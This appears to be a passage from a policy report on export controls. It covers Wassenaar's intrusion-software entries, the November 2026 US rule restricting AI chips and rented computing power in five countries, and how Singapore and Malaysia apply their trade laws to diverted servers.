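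### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed by consensus to add entries on "intrusion software" to their common list. They were responding to companies that sold spyware to governments for use against dissidents. The definition covers software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

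The members controlled the systems and programs for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The EU list covers the systems and programs in entries 4A005 and 4D004, which Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* cites.

Security researchers objected because the wording also described their work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it. Explaining the exploit to the product's maker could count as passing on technology for developing intrusion software. On a literal reading, a researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign software company about a flaw in its product, and attackers could have used the flaw while officials considered the application. Security firms had the same worry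 about sharing samples and testing tools between their offices.

In May 2015, BIS proposed rules to implement the entries. The objections were so strong that BIS never adopted the rules, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which fits an attacker's server better than a tester's tools. The American version took effect only in 2022.

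The amendment solved most of the researchers' problem, but an official can't tell the recipient or purpose from the exploit itself, which could be going to the company that will fix the flaw or to a spyware firm. Despite this difficulty, the EU went further in 2021 and added a catch-all control. According to Akin, it requires exporters to seek authorisation for unlisted surveillance items if they know or suspect that a buyer could use them for human rights abuses.

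### One file in three countries

Suppose an employee at a company's head office copies a controlled design file to a rented server in Norway, and a contractor in Brazil later opens it. The file is unclassified and unpublished, and exporting it to Norway or Brazil requires a licence. The table compares a head office in the United States with one in the United Kingdom.

| Act | American head office | British head office | Who could detect it |
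|---|---|---|---|
| The employee uploads a readable copy | Export to Norway | No licence if only people in the UK can open it | The company, through its network monitoring |
| The employee uploads an encrypted copy | Not an export if it meets the four conditions | No licence if only people in the UK can open it | The company, though its monitoring may not show what the file contains |
| The employee gives the contractor a password | Needs authorisation if the employee knows it will release the file | The company should get a licence for Brazil first | The company, through its record of permissions |
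| The contractor opens the file | Release in Brazil, which needs authorisation | Transfer from the UK to Brazil | The company or its cloud provider, through access logs |
| The contractor sends a copy to another country | Re-export | Usually outside British licensing | Probably only the contractor and the recipient |

If the contractor in Brazil is a citizen of another country, the American company may also need authorisation for that country. For a company in the EU, which does not include Norway, the upload might already be an export, depending on how the national authority reads the regulation.

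A customs-based system would miss every act in the table because the company files no declaration and no parcel reaches a border post. If the law defines exports only as goods that cross the border, prosecutors could not charge the company afterwards either. The most visible trace might be the company's payment to the contractor. Even if the employee had carried the file to Norway on a laptop, an airport officer who saw the laptop would not have known the file was on it.

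Intelligence agencies might notice a suspicious transfer, but they could not watch every connection, and strong encryption would hide the file's contents. The relaxation of encryption export controls in 2000 made such encryption easier to get.

### What replaces the border check

The company that holds the file has to make the checks that a customs officer would otherwise make. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* holds the owner of the technology solely responsible, even when a cloud provider manages access on its behalf. Before letting a provider manage access, the owner has to find out where the provider's staff are and what they can open. It also has to obtain the licence before anyone abroad gains access. If a group of foreign colleagues can see a folder, the owner needs the licence before an employee saves the file there.

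The company then has to keep records that an inspector can check. British compliance officers ask for a description of the technology and its control list entry, the recipient and destination, the employee who made the transfer, and the date. They audit companies that use open licences, which cover repeated transfers, and those that use individual licences for technology. An inspector could compare the licence with the server's access log. If the licence names one contractor in Brazil and the log shows a second account opening the file from elsewhere, the company has to explain that access. Foreign access must also stop when the licence expires, and an inspector can use the log to check that it did.

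BIS describes technical precautions for some encryption software that companies offer online. The download system checks whether the requester's internet address appears to belong to a foreign government, warns that export rules apply, and makes the requester confirm that no government will use the software. These checks are cheap for companies to run, but they rely heavily on the requester's honesty. A government buyer can use a non-government address and give a false confirmation.

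Files can also leak through staff. Under one US exemption for foreign companies, the company screens employees of other nationalities for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. It keeps the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and shows them to BIS on request. This helps BIS supervise companies in countries where it has no inspectors.

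Records and audits work best against carelessness, and against companies that expect to need another licence. They are much less effective against an employee who copies a file to sell it, or a company that never tells the authorities it has the file. An audit also comes after the transfer, when officials can punish the company but not retrieve the copies. The holder's security therefore matters more than the inspection. Useful measures include limiting who can download the file and storing the logs where the people they record cannot alter them.

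A state building its first control system could start with the few local companies that hold controlled files under American or European rules, since some already keep records for the supplier's government. The state would need a law that counts foreign access to those files as an export, the power to demand the companies' logs, and at least one inspector who can understand them.

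## The US rule of November 2026: chips and rented computing power abroad

Letting a foreign customer use software on a company's own server may not count as an export, and for years the United States treated rented computing power much the same way. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best AI chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 the United States restricted these rentals worldwide and began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to five countries. Both measures apply even in states with no export controls of their own, because American export law covers the chip wherever it goes.

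### American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips

The United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods as well as over people and places. According to *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a law-firm note from December 2024 (Mondaq), American rules cover items of US origin, items shipped from the United States, foreign products whose American content exceeds a set share (usually 25 per cent), and some foreign products made with American technology or equipment. A company may need an American licence to re-export any of these items or to pass them to someone else in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

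AI chips usually fall under the last ground, the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, so a server can reach Thailand without entering the United States. A rule of this kind has two tests (Holland & Knight, 2024). The first concerns the product and how it was made, and advanced chips meet it easily because nearly every factory able to make them uses American equipment. The second concerns the destination, end use or end user. For advanced computing chips, it covers every destination in the world, and the November rule did not change this (Morrison Foerster).

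Suppose a Malaysian firm assembles the forty AI servers with chips made in Taiwan, and a Thai trading company sells them to a data centre in a country without export controls. The chips stay under American jurisdiction after the firm builds them into servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Thai company's sale is therefore a re-export under American law, even if the company has no American staff or customers. If the sale needs a licence and the company doesn't have one, the company breaks American law, and BIS can put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American technology.

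### From a ban on China to country quotas

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls, restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chips could still reach China through other countries, so in October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also began requiring licences for chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. US rules call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

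In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. It sorted countries into three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. Eighteen allies and partners, including South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, had almost unrestricted access, dozens of other countries had quotas, and countries under arms embargoes had no access.

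Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. BIS could double the quota for a government that committed to protecting the chips. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small orders. Companies that passed a security review could build larger data centres.

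The doubled quota gave governments an incentive to improve their safeguards, but the groups did not closely match the quality of national controls. India and Poland were both in the middle group, although India belonged to three of the four regimes and Poland was an EU member.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

Companies never had to comply with most of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would later replace it. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the administration kept the licence requirements for most Gulf states and lifted them for other countries, including India and Malaysia. The older controls on China remained.

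The announcement left exporters unsure which parts of the older controls still applied. Some apparently thought they could supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that they needed one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). By then a year had passed, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

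Rentals were an even larger gap. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The 2023 wording, "for an entity", did not expressly mention rentals either. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power back into China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

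BIS warned in May 2025 that training a model for a Chinese company could support a prohibited military or weapons use. The warning made some rentals risky, but a company training an ordinary commercial model could reasonably think doing so was allowed.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, when the new interim final rule took effect. An interim final rule has legal force immediately, but the agency accepts comments and may amend it. The comment period for this rule ends on 19 January 2027.

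### Licences for five countries

Advanced chips, and servers containing them, now need an American licence if they are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers sales within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. (The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement.)

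BIS reviews each application individually. It considers how effective the destination country's export control system is and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review and an ANI report in Asianet Newsable, *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A government that builds a working licensing office may therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips. India also earned better treatment through its controls, but only after years of negotiation, whereas this rule makes a country's controls part of the licensing policy.

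Neither account mentions a score or a minimum standard, so a government can't know how much a new law would help. Singapore is on the list despite ranking 5th in the Peddling Peril Index, which mostly measures nuclear trade controls.

No licence is needed if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead report its shipments to BIS every month, naming the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, expects the rule to affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their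 chips. Those that rent from an American provider will be less affected.

The exception makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more, since it can fine them and question their managers. It also favours American business, which will make it harder to persuade the Indonesian or Malaysian government of the security argument.

### Rented computing power

The rule's other main control applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from the arms-embargoed group or Macau. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

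The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more computing power to Chinese companies than the limit allows, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips neither move nor change owner. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it imported the chips itself. According to WilmerHale, there is no exception for data centres run by American companies. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence but still has to observe the limit on Chinese customers.

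The limit does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as an online shop does. The supplier has to file a report with BIS to use this exemption, and a system that generates new content does not qualify. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because a chip used for recommendations can be switched to training a language model the same day.

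### Counting to twelve million

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or about 15,832. A data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay below the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a rounder figure of 750.

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That implies roughly 36,000 TPP each, which matches Nvidia's B200. The table assumes eight chips in each server.

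| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most full servers within the limit | TPP of forty servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 | 5.1 million |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 | 11.5 million |

The forty servers would stay below the limit with either chip, though only just with the newer one. A supplier would still need a BIS licence to export or re-export them to Malaysia unless the recipient was American, because that requirement has no such threshold.

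An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. Suppose it rents one Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 300 on the Indonesian island of Batam. The first site provides about 7.9 million TPP and the second about 4.7 million, each below the limit. Their total of about 12.7 million is above it, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked.

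It is less clear how to count the chips when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" receive, which suggests adding the two rentals together, while National Law Review describes access for "a company", which suggests counting them separately. The rule's preamble uses both forms. A cautious operator would add the rentals together until BIS clarifies this.

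The limit also applies to capacity at a given moment, regardless of how long the customer uses it. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without triggering it, but would trigger it by renting 800 for a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same training in about five months. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit probably restricts the leading Chinese developers more than smaller ones.

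A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. The rule would not count these chips together, because it does so only for linked sites. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across all five, but the company could easily run copies of a finished model at each.

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let suppliers send a buyer more than twice as much. The comparison is imperfect because the old limit applied to what one buyer received in a year, while the new one applies to how much of a data centre's capacity serves a particular group of customers. A data centre with 100,000 chips and no Chinese customers would be far below the new limit.

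### Finding out who the customer is

The supplier must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether persons from the restricted group own or control any customer, directly or through other companies. For a customer registered in Singapore, this could mean tracing ownership through a holding company in the Cayman Islands to a parent in Shanghai.

A data centre may refuse to hand over this information, or may not have it. National Law Review calls that a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight go further, saying the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. On either reading, a data centre that withholds the information to protect its customers' privacy may not get its next delivery.

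The checks also extend to the customer's customers. According to Holland & Knight, the control applies if a company from outside the restricted group rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. The chip supplier is at least two contracts away from that work, so it can ask about the work but will usually have to accept the answer it gets.

### Existing services and the threat to governments

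Data centres that already provided more than the limit to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator could have trouble working out what it would be violating.

BIS also claims that some of the older arrangements were illegal from the start. It says the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" already applied when a Chinese company was the buyer, or when it remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its assertions about past arrangements contestable, which seems fair, given the earlier advice that computing services were outside the regulations. A company that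 relied on that advice now has to choose between reporting conduct it thought was legal and risking a BIS inquiry.

The last threat is to governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export rules. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. An import restriction would hurt exporters with no connection to AI chips, such as furniture or clothing makers. BIS does not define tolerance in the preamble. A state with no legal power to stop a shipment could be accused of tolerating evasion for doing nothing, and would find it difficult to show that it had tried to stop it.

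### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This range is hard to use for policy because the low end would mean existing controls were working fairly well and the high end would mean they were failing badly.

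The range is wide because analysts have to guess how many cases remain hidden from the ones that prosecutors, journalists or traders have revealed. Hendrichs says most reported cases of the last two years, whether they involved chips or computing power, passed through Southeast Asia. This pattern supports the choice of four of the five countries, but it may partly reflect where investigators and reporters have been looking.

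Sales figures can give a misleading estimate of how many chips are diverted. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, while only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister says that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country, so the difference does not measure smuggling. To estimate diversion from sales, researchers would need to know where each shipment went and whether the chips were still there a year later.

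Estimates of smuggling also leave out rentals, because rented chips don't go missing. Yet a Chinese company that rented 10,000 chips in Malaysia before November 2026 had much the same computing power as one that smuggled 10,000 into Shenzhen.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, to help enforce export controls. In late 2025, Nvidia was reported to have built optional software of this kind for its customers. The November rule does not seem to require location verification. National Law Review describes duties involving licences, reports and customer records, none of which requires a signal from the chip.

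One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

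A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because congestion can delay the answer from a chip that is where its owner says it is. The key also has to be hard to extract, or a smuggler could put it on a cheap computer in Singapore that answers for chips in China. A chip that stops answering may be in Shenzhen or may have broken down, so an inspector still has to visit.

Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not affect rentals, because a rented chip is already where its licence allows it to be. Controlling rentals requires checking the customer's account.

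### Whether American law can stand in for local law

The American rules have some advantages for a state with no control system. They apply at once, without the state having to pass a law or set up a licensing office, and they continue to apply when the chips are resold. Unlike the Emirati arrangement, which had to be negotiated, they need no consent from the host government. They can also affect behaviour without an inspector. Hendrichs says that financing waits when a company can't tell its lender when the chips will arrive, and a bank that insists on seeing the American licence enforces American law more thoroughly than most customs services could. CNA reports that data-centre deals in Malaysia were put on hold even before the rule came out.

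As with the Emirati agreement, this works less well against a trader who plans a single resale or a customer who lies convincingly. BIS sees the papers that suppliers send it, but the data centre's operator holds the records of accounts, payments and network addresses. If a Chinese company rents through an intermediary in a third country, the clues will mostly be in those records. A local regulator could demand them under its own law. BIS can threaten to stop future deliveries if it does not get them, but it first needs a reason to ask.

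Inspections also depend on the host government's cooperation. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes a policy BIS adopted that year of considering companies for its restricted lists when their government prevented an inspection. This gives governments a strong incentive to let inspectors in. An inspection may still leave suspicions unresolved. American officials checked chips on site at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025, but in November 2026 the company was still under scrutiny over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

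Staffing also limits enforcement. The same 2022 note expected the first controls to heavily burden BIS's enforcement. The agency has since taken on licences for many more countries, and now must also handle monthly shipment reports, records of customer checks and perhaps many admissions about past rentals. Officials could use software to sort the reports, but they would still need people to investigate the suspicious ones, preferably people who can read company registers in Thai or Indonesian.

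The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS's best answer is probably that it is controlling the use of chips, not the cloud service, and that it already had the power to do so. A court might accept that argument more readily for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company bought years ago without any such condition.

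States that rely on American law are also exposed to changes in American politics. In January 2025 Malaysia was due to have a quota, in May it was free of licence requirements, and in November 2026 it needed licences again. Most of these changes were not due to Malaysia's own law. American policy towards China also changed in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. A government that had relied entirely on Washington would have had no rules of its own when American requirements lapsed.

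### Sovereignty and China's response

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion*, 2026) and accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The commerce ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

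American officials have defended the rule's purpose more than its reach. The Commerce Department says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. On 20 November, a day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He offered no concession and had little reason to, since his department had helped to write the rule.

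China's complaint about jurisdiction is weaker because China makes similar claims itself. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them under a trade truce. The countries that host the data centres have a stronger complaint. An operator in Indonesia may now need American permission to rent an Indonesian-owned computer to a customer whom Indonesian law allows it to serve. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, said in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that investors once had to comply only with Indonesian rules and now also have to consider American ones.

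Supporters of the rule can argue that nobody has a right to American technology and that a seller may attach conditions. This is a good argument for chips sold after November 2026, whose buyers knew the terms, but a weaker one for chips already in place. It also doesn't settle who should enforce the conditions. Singapore has offered to help with American checks but maintains that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police could act against a trader only for a local offence, such as a false customs declaration.

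## Singapore and Malaysia: existing trade laws applied to AI chips

Singapore and Malaysia had export control laws long before the United States began requiring licences for chips sent to them in November 2026. Both parliaments wrote those laws mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the laws are poorly suited to AI chips. Singapore has instead used fraud charges to prosecute people suspected of diverting servers, while Malaysia has interpreted a weapons provision broadly enough to cover chips.

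### Why a port outside the regimes copied their lists

Singapore belongs to none of the four regimes, but its Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 was the first export control law in South-East Asia and came before Resolution 1540. A former state prosecutor, writing in the manual by Michel and colleagues, attributes the law to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the anthrax letters in the United States, and the arrest in Singapore of militants planning attacks there. The older trade law covered military goods but not dual-use ones.

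Singapore also had a commercial reason. It is the world's busiest transhipment port, and in 2021 it handled more transhipment traffic than the next three ports combined. A smuggling scandal would have damaged its reputation, but slow licensing would have raised traders' costs. The trade ministry consulted several hundred companies before the Act, and the first control list held only about a third of the items on the regimes' lists. The government added the rest once officials and traders had some practice.

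Singapore now bases its control list on the Wassenaar munitions list and the EU's dual-use list. This suits a port that trades with everyone, because neither Chinese nor American traders can easily accuse Singapore of inventing an entry to hurt them when dozens of governments have agreed on it. Singapore doesn't have that protection for items that only one government controls.

### One office for permits and inspections

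Singapore Customs issues the permits, registers and audits brokers, inspects cargo and answers other governments' enquiries, according to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. An agency under the trade ministry had the job at first. Because Customs now has both the permit records and the inspectors, an officer who opens a container doesn't have to ask another ministry whether the exporter had permission.

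Regular exporters can obtain a bulk permit, valid for up to three years, instead of applying for each shipment. To qualify, they need a good record and an internal compliance programme that includes end-user screening, staff training and audits. This leaves officials more time for unfamiliar companies. An applicant can appeal a refusal within 30 days to the trade minister, whose decision is final.

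On a first conviction for exporting listed goods without a permit, a court can impose a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison. If forty AI servers were on the list and worth S$12 million, the maximum fine would be S$36 million. A fixed fine of S$100,000 would be a minor expense for someone exporting that much hardware.

### Transit, brokering and electronic transfers

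The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) controls goods that only pass through Singapore less strictly than exports. It defines goods in transit as those that stay on the same ship or aircraft, and transhipped goods as those that are unloaded and leave again under a single transport document that names no buyer in Singapore. Separate schedules list the goods that need a permit for transit or transhipment.

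However, any item on the full control list needs a permit if it stays in a free trade zone for more than 45 days after arriving by sea, or 21 days after arriving by air. It also needs one if it moves between free trade zones, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The time limits make it harder to store goods in a warehouse until a buyer is found, though a well-organised smuggler can still move them within six weeks.

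The brokering rules cover people in Singapore who arrange a sale between two foreign countries, even if the goods never pass through Singapore. The rules apply only if the broker knows, or has reason to believe, that the deal will move controlled goods from one country to the other. Courts have imprisoned two people for brokering arms to Syria, one for 9 months and the other for 18. For dual-use goods, the duty to register depends on a separate brokering list, so a Singapore agent who arranges a sale of servers from Taiwan to Thailand needs to register only if the servers are on that list.

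Singapore defines an electronic transfer about as broadly as the EU does. The definition includes making technology on a computer in Singapore available to someone abroad, and as under the British rules, that person can be the sender while travelling. The rule applies only to listed technology and technology with a suspected weapons use, so it would usually not cover renting out the forty servers.

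### Chips that only the United States controls

Singapore's current list took effect on 1 December 2025, but it follows the EU's 2024 list. The EU added advanced computing circuits in its next list, in force from 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). Singapore's list therefore does not include that addition.

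Copying the newer list may not solve the problem. The University of Liège gives field programmable logic devices as its example of the new circuits, and these are a different kind of chip from Nvidia's AI processors. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list highlights from the 2025 update* (2025) puts integrated circuits in entry 3A501. In the numbering that Singapore uses, the first digit after the letter shows which regime agreed the control, from 0 for Wassenaar to 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 5 means that none of them did. If Singapore keeps copying the whole EU list, it will start to enforce controls that no regime has agreed, although it has said it does not do this for the United States.

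The Act can still apply to AI servers. A server with high enough 64-bit performance could match one of the older computer entries from Wassenaar. The catch-all also applies if the exporter suspects that the servers will help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them. Unlike India's catch-all, it does not mention other military uses. A Singapore company that sold unlisted AI servers to a Chinese maker of chatbots, or even of military radios, would probably not violate the Act.

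Singapore already has the legal power to close the gap, so whether to close it is a matter of policy. Section 4A lets the trade minister list any goods that have both military and non-military uses. AI chips clearly qualify, and the minister could add them with an order in the government gazette, without going back to parliament.

### Server diversion as fraud

On 26 February 2025, Singapore police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip-off, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers probably contained Nvidia chips subject to American export controls, but he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia.

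The alleged crime is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors do not have to show where the servers ended up. Suppliers ask buyers who will use the servers because of American rules. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors allege that people at the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. In a separate charge, a man allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

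Prosecutors charged four companies in the case in July 2026 and added money-laundering charges, and police froze a house worth about S$55 million. In November, prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that these two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, for more than US$100 million. The authorities don't claim that every server held Nvidia chips. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

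Singapore can use fraud law without adopting the American control list, and the money-laundering charges let prosecutors pursue people further along the chain. The fifth defendant faces up to ten years in prison on each of his 41 charges, five times the maximum for a first offence under the strategic goods law.

But a fraud charge requires a false statement. A buyer that openly tells a careless supplier it plans to resell the servers in Malaysia deceives nobody. Prosecutors would also struggle if the supplier's own staff knew the real destination. This is plausible, since in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. That case is separate from the Singapore one, and the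 company does not face charges.

In a fraud case, much of the evidence is also abroad, because the American supplier holds the order forms, the end-user statements and the emails about them. Singapore can search a trader's office, but it needs the supplier or the US government to confirm what the trader told the supplier. Under a permit system, the trader would have made its statement to Singapore Customs.

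### Malaysia's directive of July 2025

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 works much like Singapore's law. It requires permits to export, tranship or bring in transit the goods on a strategic items list, and requires brokers to register. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry runs the system through a secretariat and an official called the Strategic Trade Controller.

On 14 July 2025 the Controller issued Directive No. 1/2025 on advanced AI chips. He did not add the chips to the strategic items list. He used section 12 of the Act, a catch-all for unlisted items that may help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law-firm note, sets out the procedure, which runs as follows for a company that wants to send forty servers abroad:

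1. The company checks whether the servers match the technical descriptions in an annex. According to Baker McKenzie, the ministry largely took these from the American rules, including thresholds for total processing performance. The entry for chips, 3U090, mirrors the American 3A090.
2. It considers whether it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone may use the servers for a "restricted activity". This means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do.
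3. If so, it sends the secretariat an assessment form at least 30 days before the shipment.
4. The secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.
5. If it needs one, the company applies with the manufacturer's classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

An individual who knowingly fails to give the notice faces a fine of up to RM10 million and up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximum penalties are halved for someone who acted without knowledge. Because the duty to give notice starts with knowledge, this lower tier presumably covers exporters who had grounds for suspicion and ignored them.

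According to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report, the ministry said in its press statement that all high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving Malaysia would need permits. The directive does not cover imports, but it applies to chips from any country. An exporter who read only the directive might never apply for a permit, although the press statement implies that every export of these American chips needs one.

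### Whether a weapons catch-all can control chips

On a plain reading, section 12 gives the ministry power only over sales with a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. A directive cannot normally extend the Act it is issued under, so an exporter would have a good case in court if the secretariat held up a shipment of servers to an ordinary software company. Rahmat Lim & Partners read the notice requirement this narrowly but leave open whether the ministry will enforce it more broadly.

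The ministry's best argument probably rests on the second half of the definition, which makes a transaction with someone engaged in weapons work a restricted activity even if the servers are for a chatbot. A sale to a Chinese university that also does missile research could therefore qualify. The American warning of May 2025, that training AI models for Chinese companies could support weapons programmes, might also give exporters grounds for suspicion. But a general warning about a whole country's companies is weak evidence about a particular buyer, and a court might want more before sending someone to prison.

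A more serious, practical weakness is that the company decides for itself whether it suspects anything, and one that plans to divert the servers will not report a suspicion. Customs officers who find the forty servers have to establish what the exporter knew about the end use rather than simply ask for a permit, and they are unlikely to manage that at the dockside. The re-export licence requirement has the same problem because it applies only to exporters who have already come forward.

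Heavy penalties may still persuade honest companies to send the form when in doubt, which would give officials a record of buyers and destinations. That record may be most of what the directive has achieved, but outsiders can't tell because the ministry has not published figures for notices, refusals or prosecutions.

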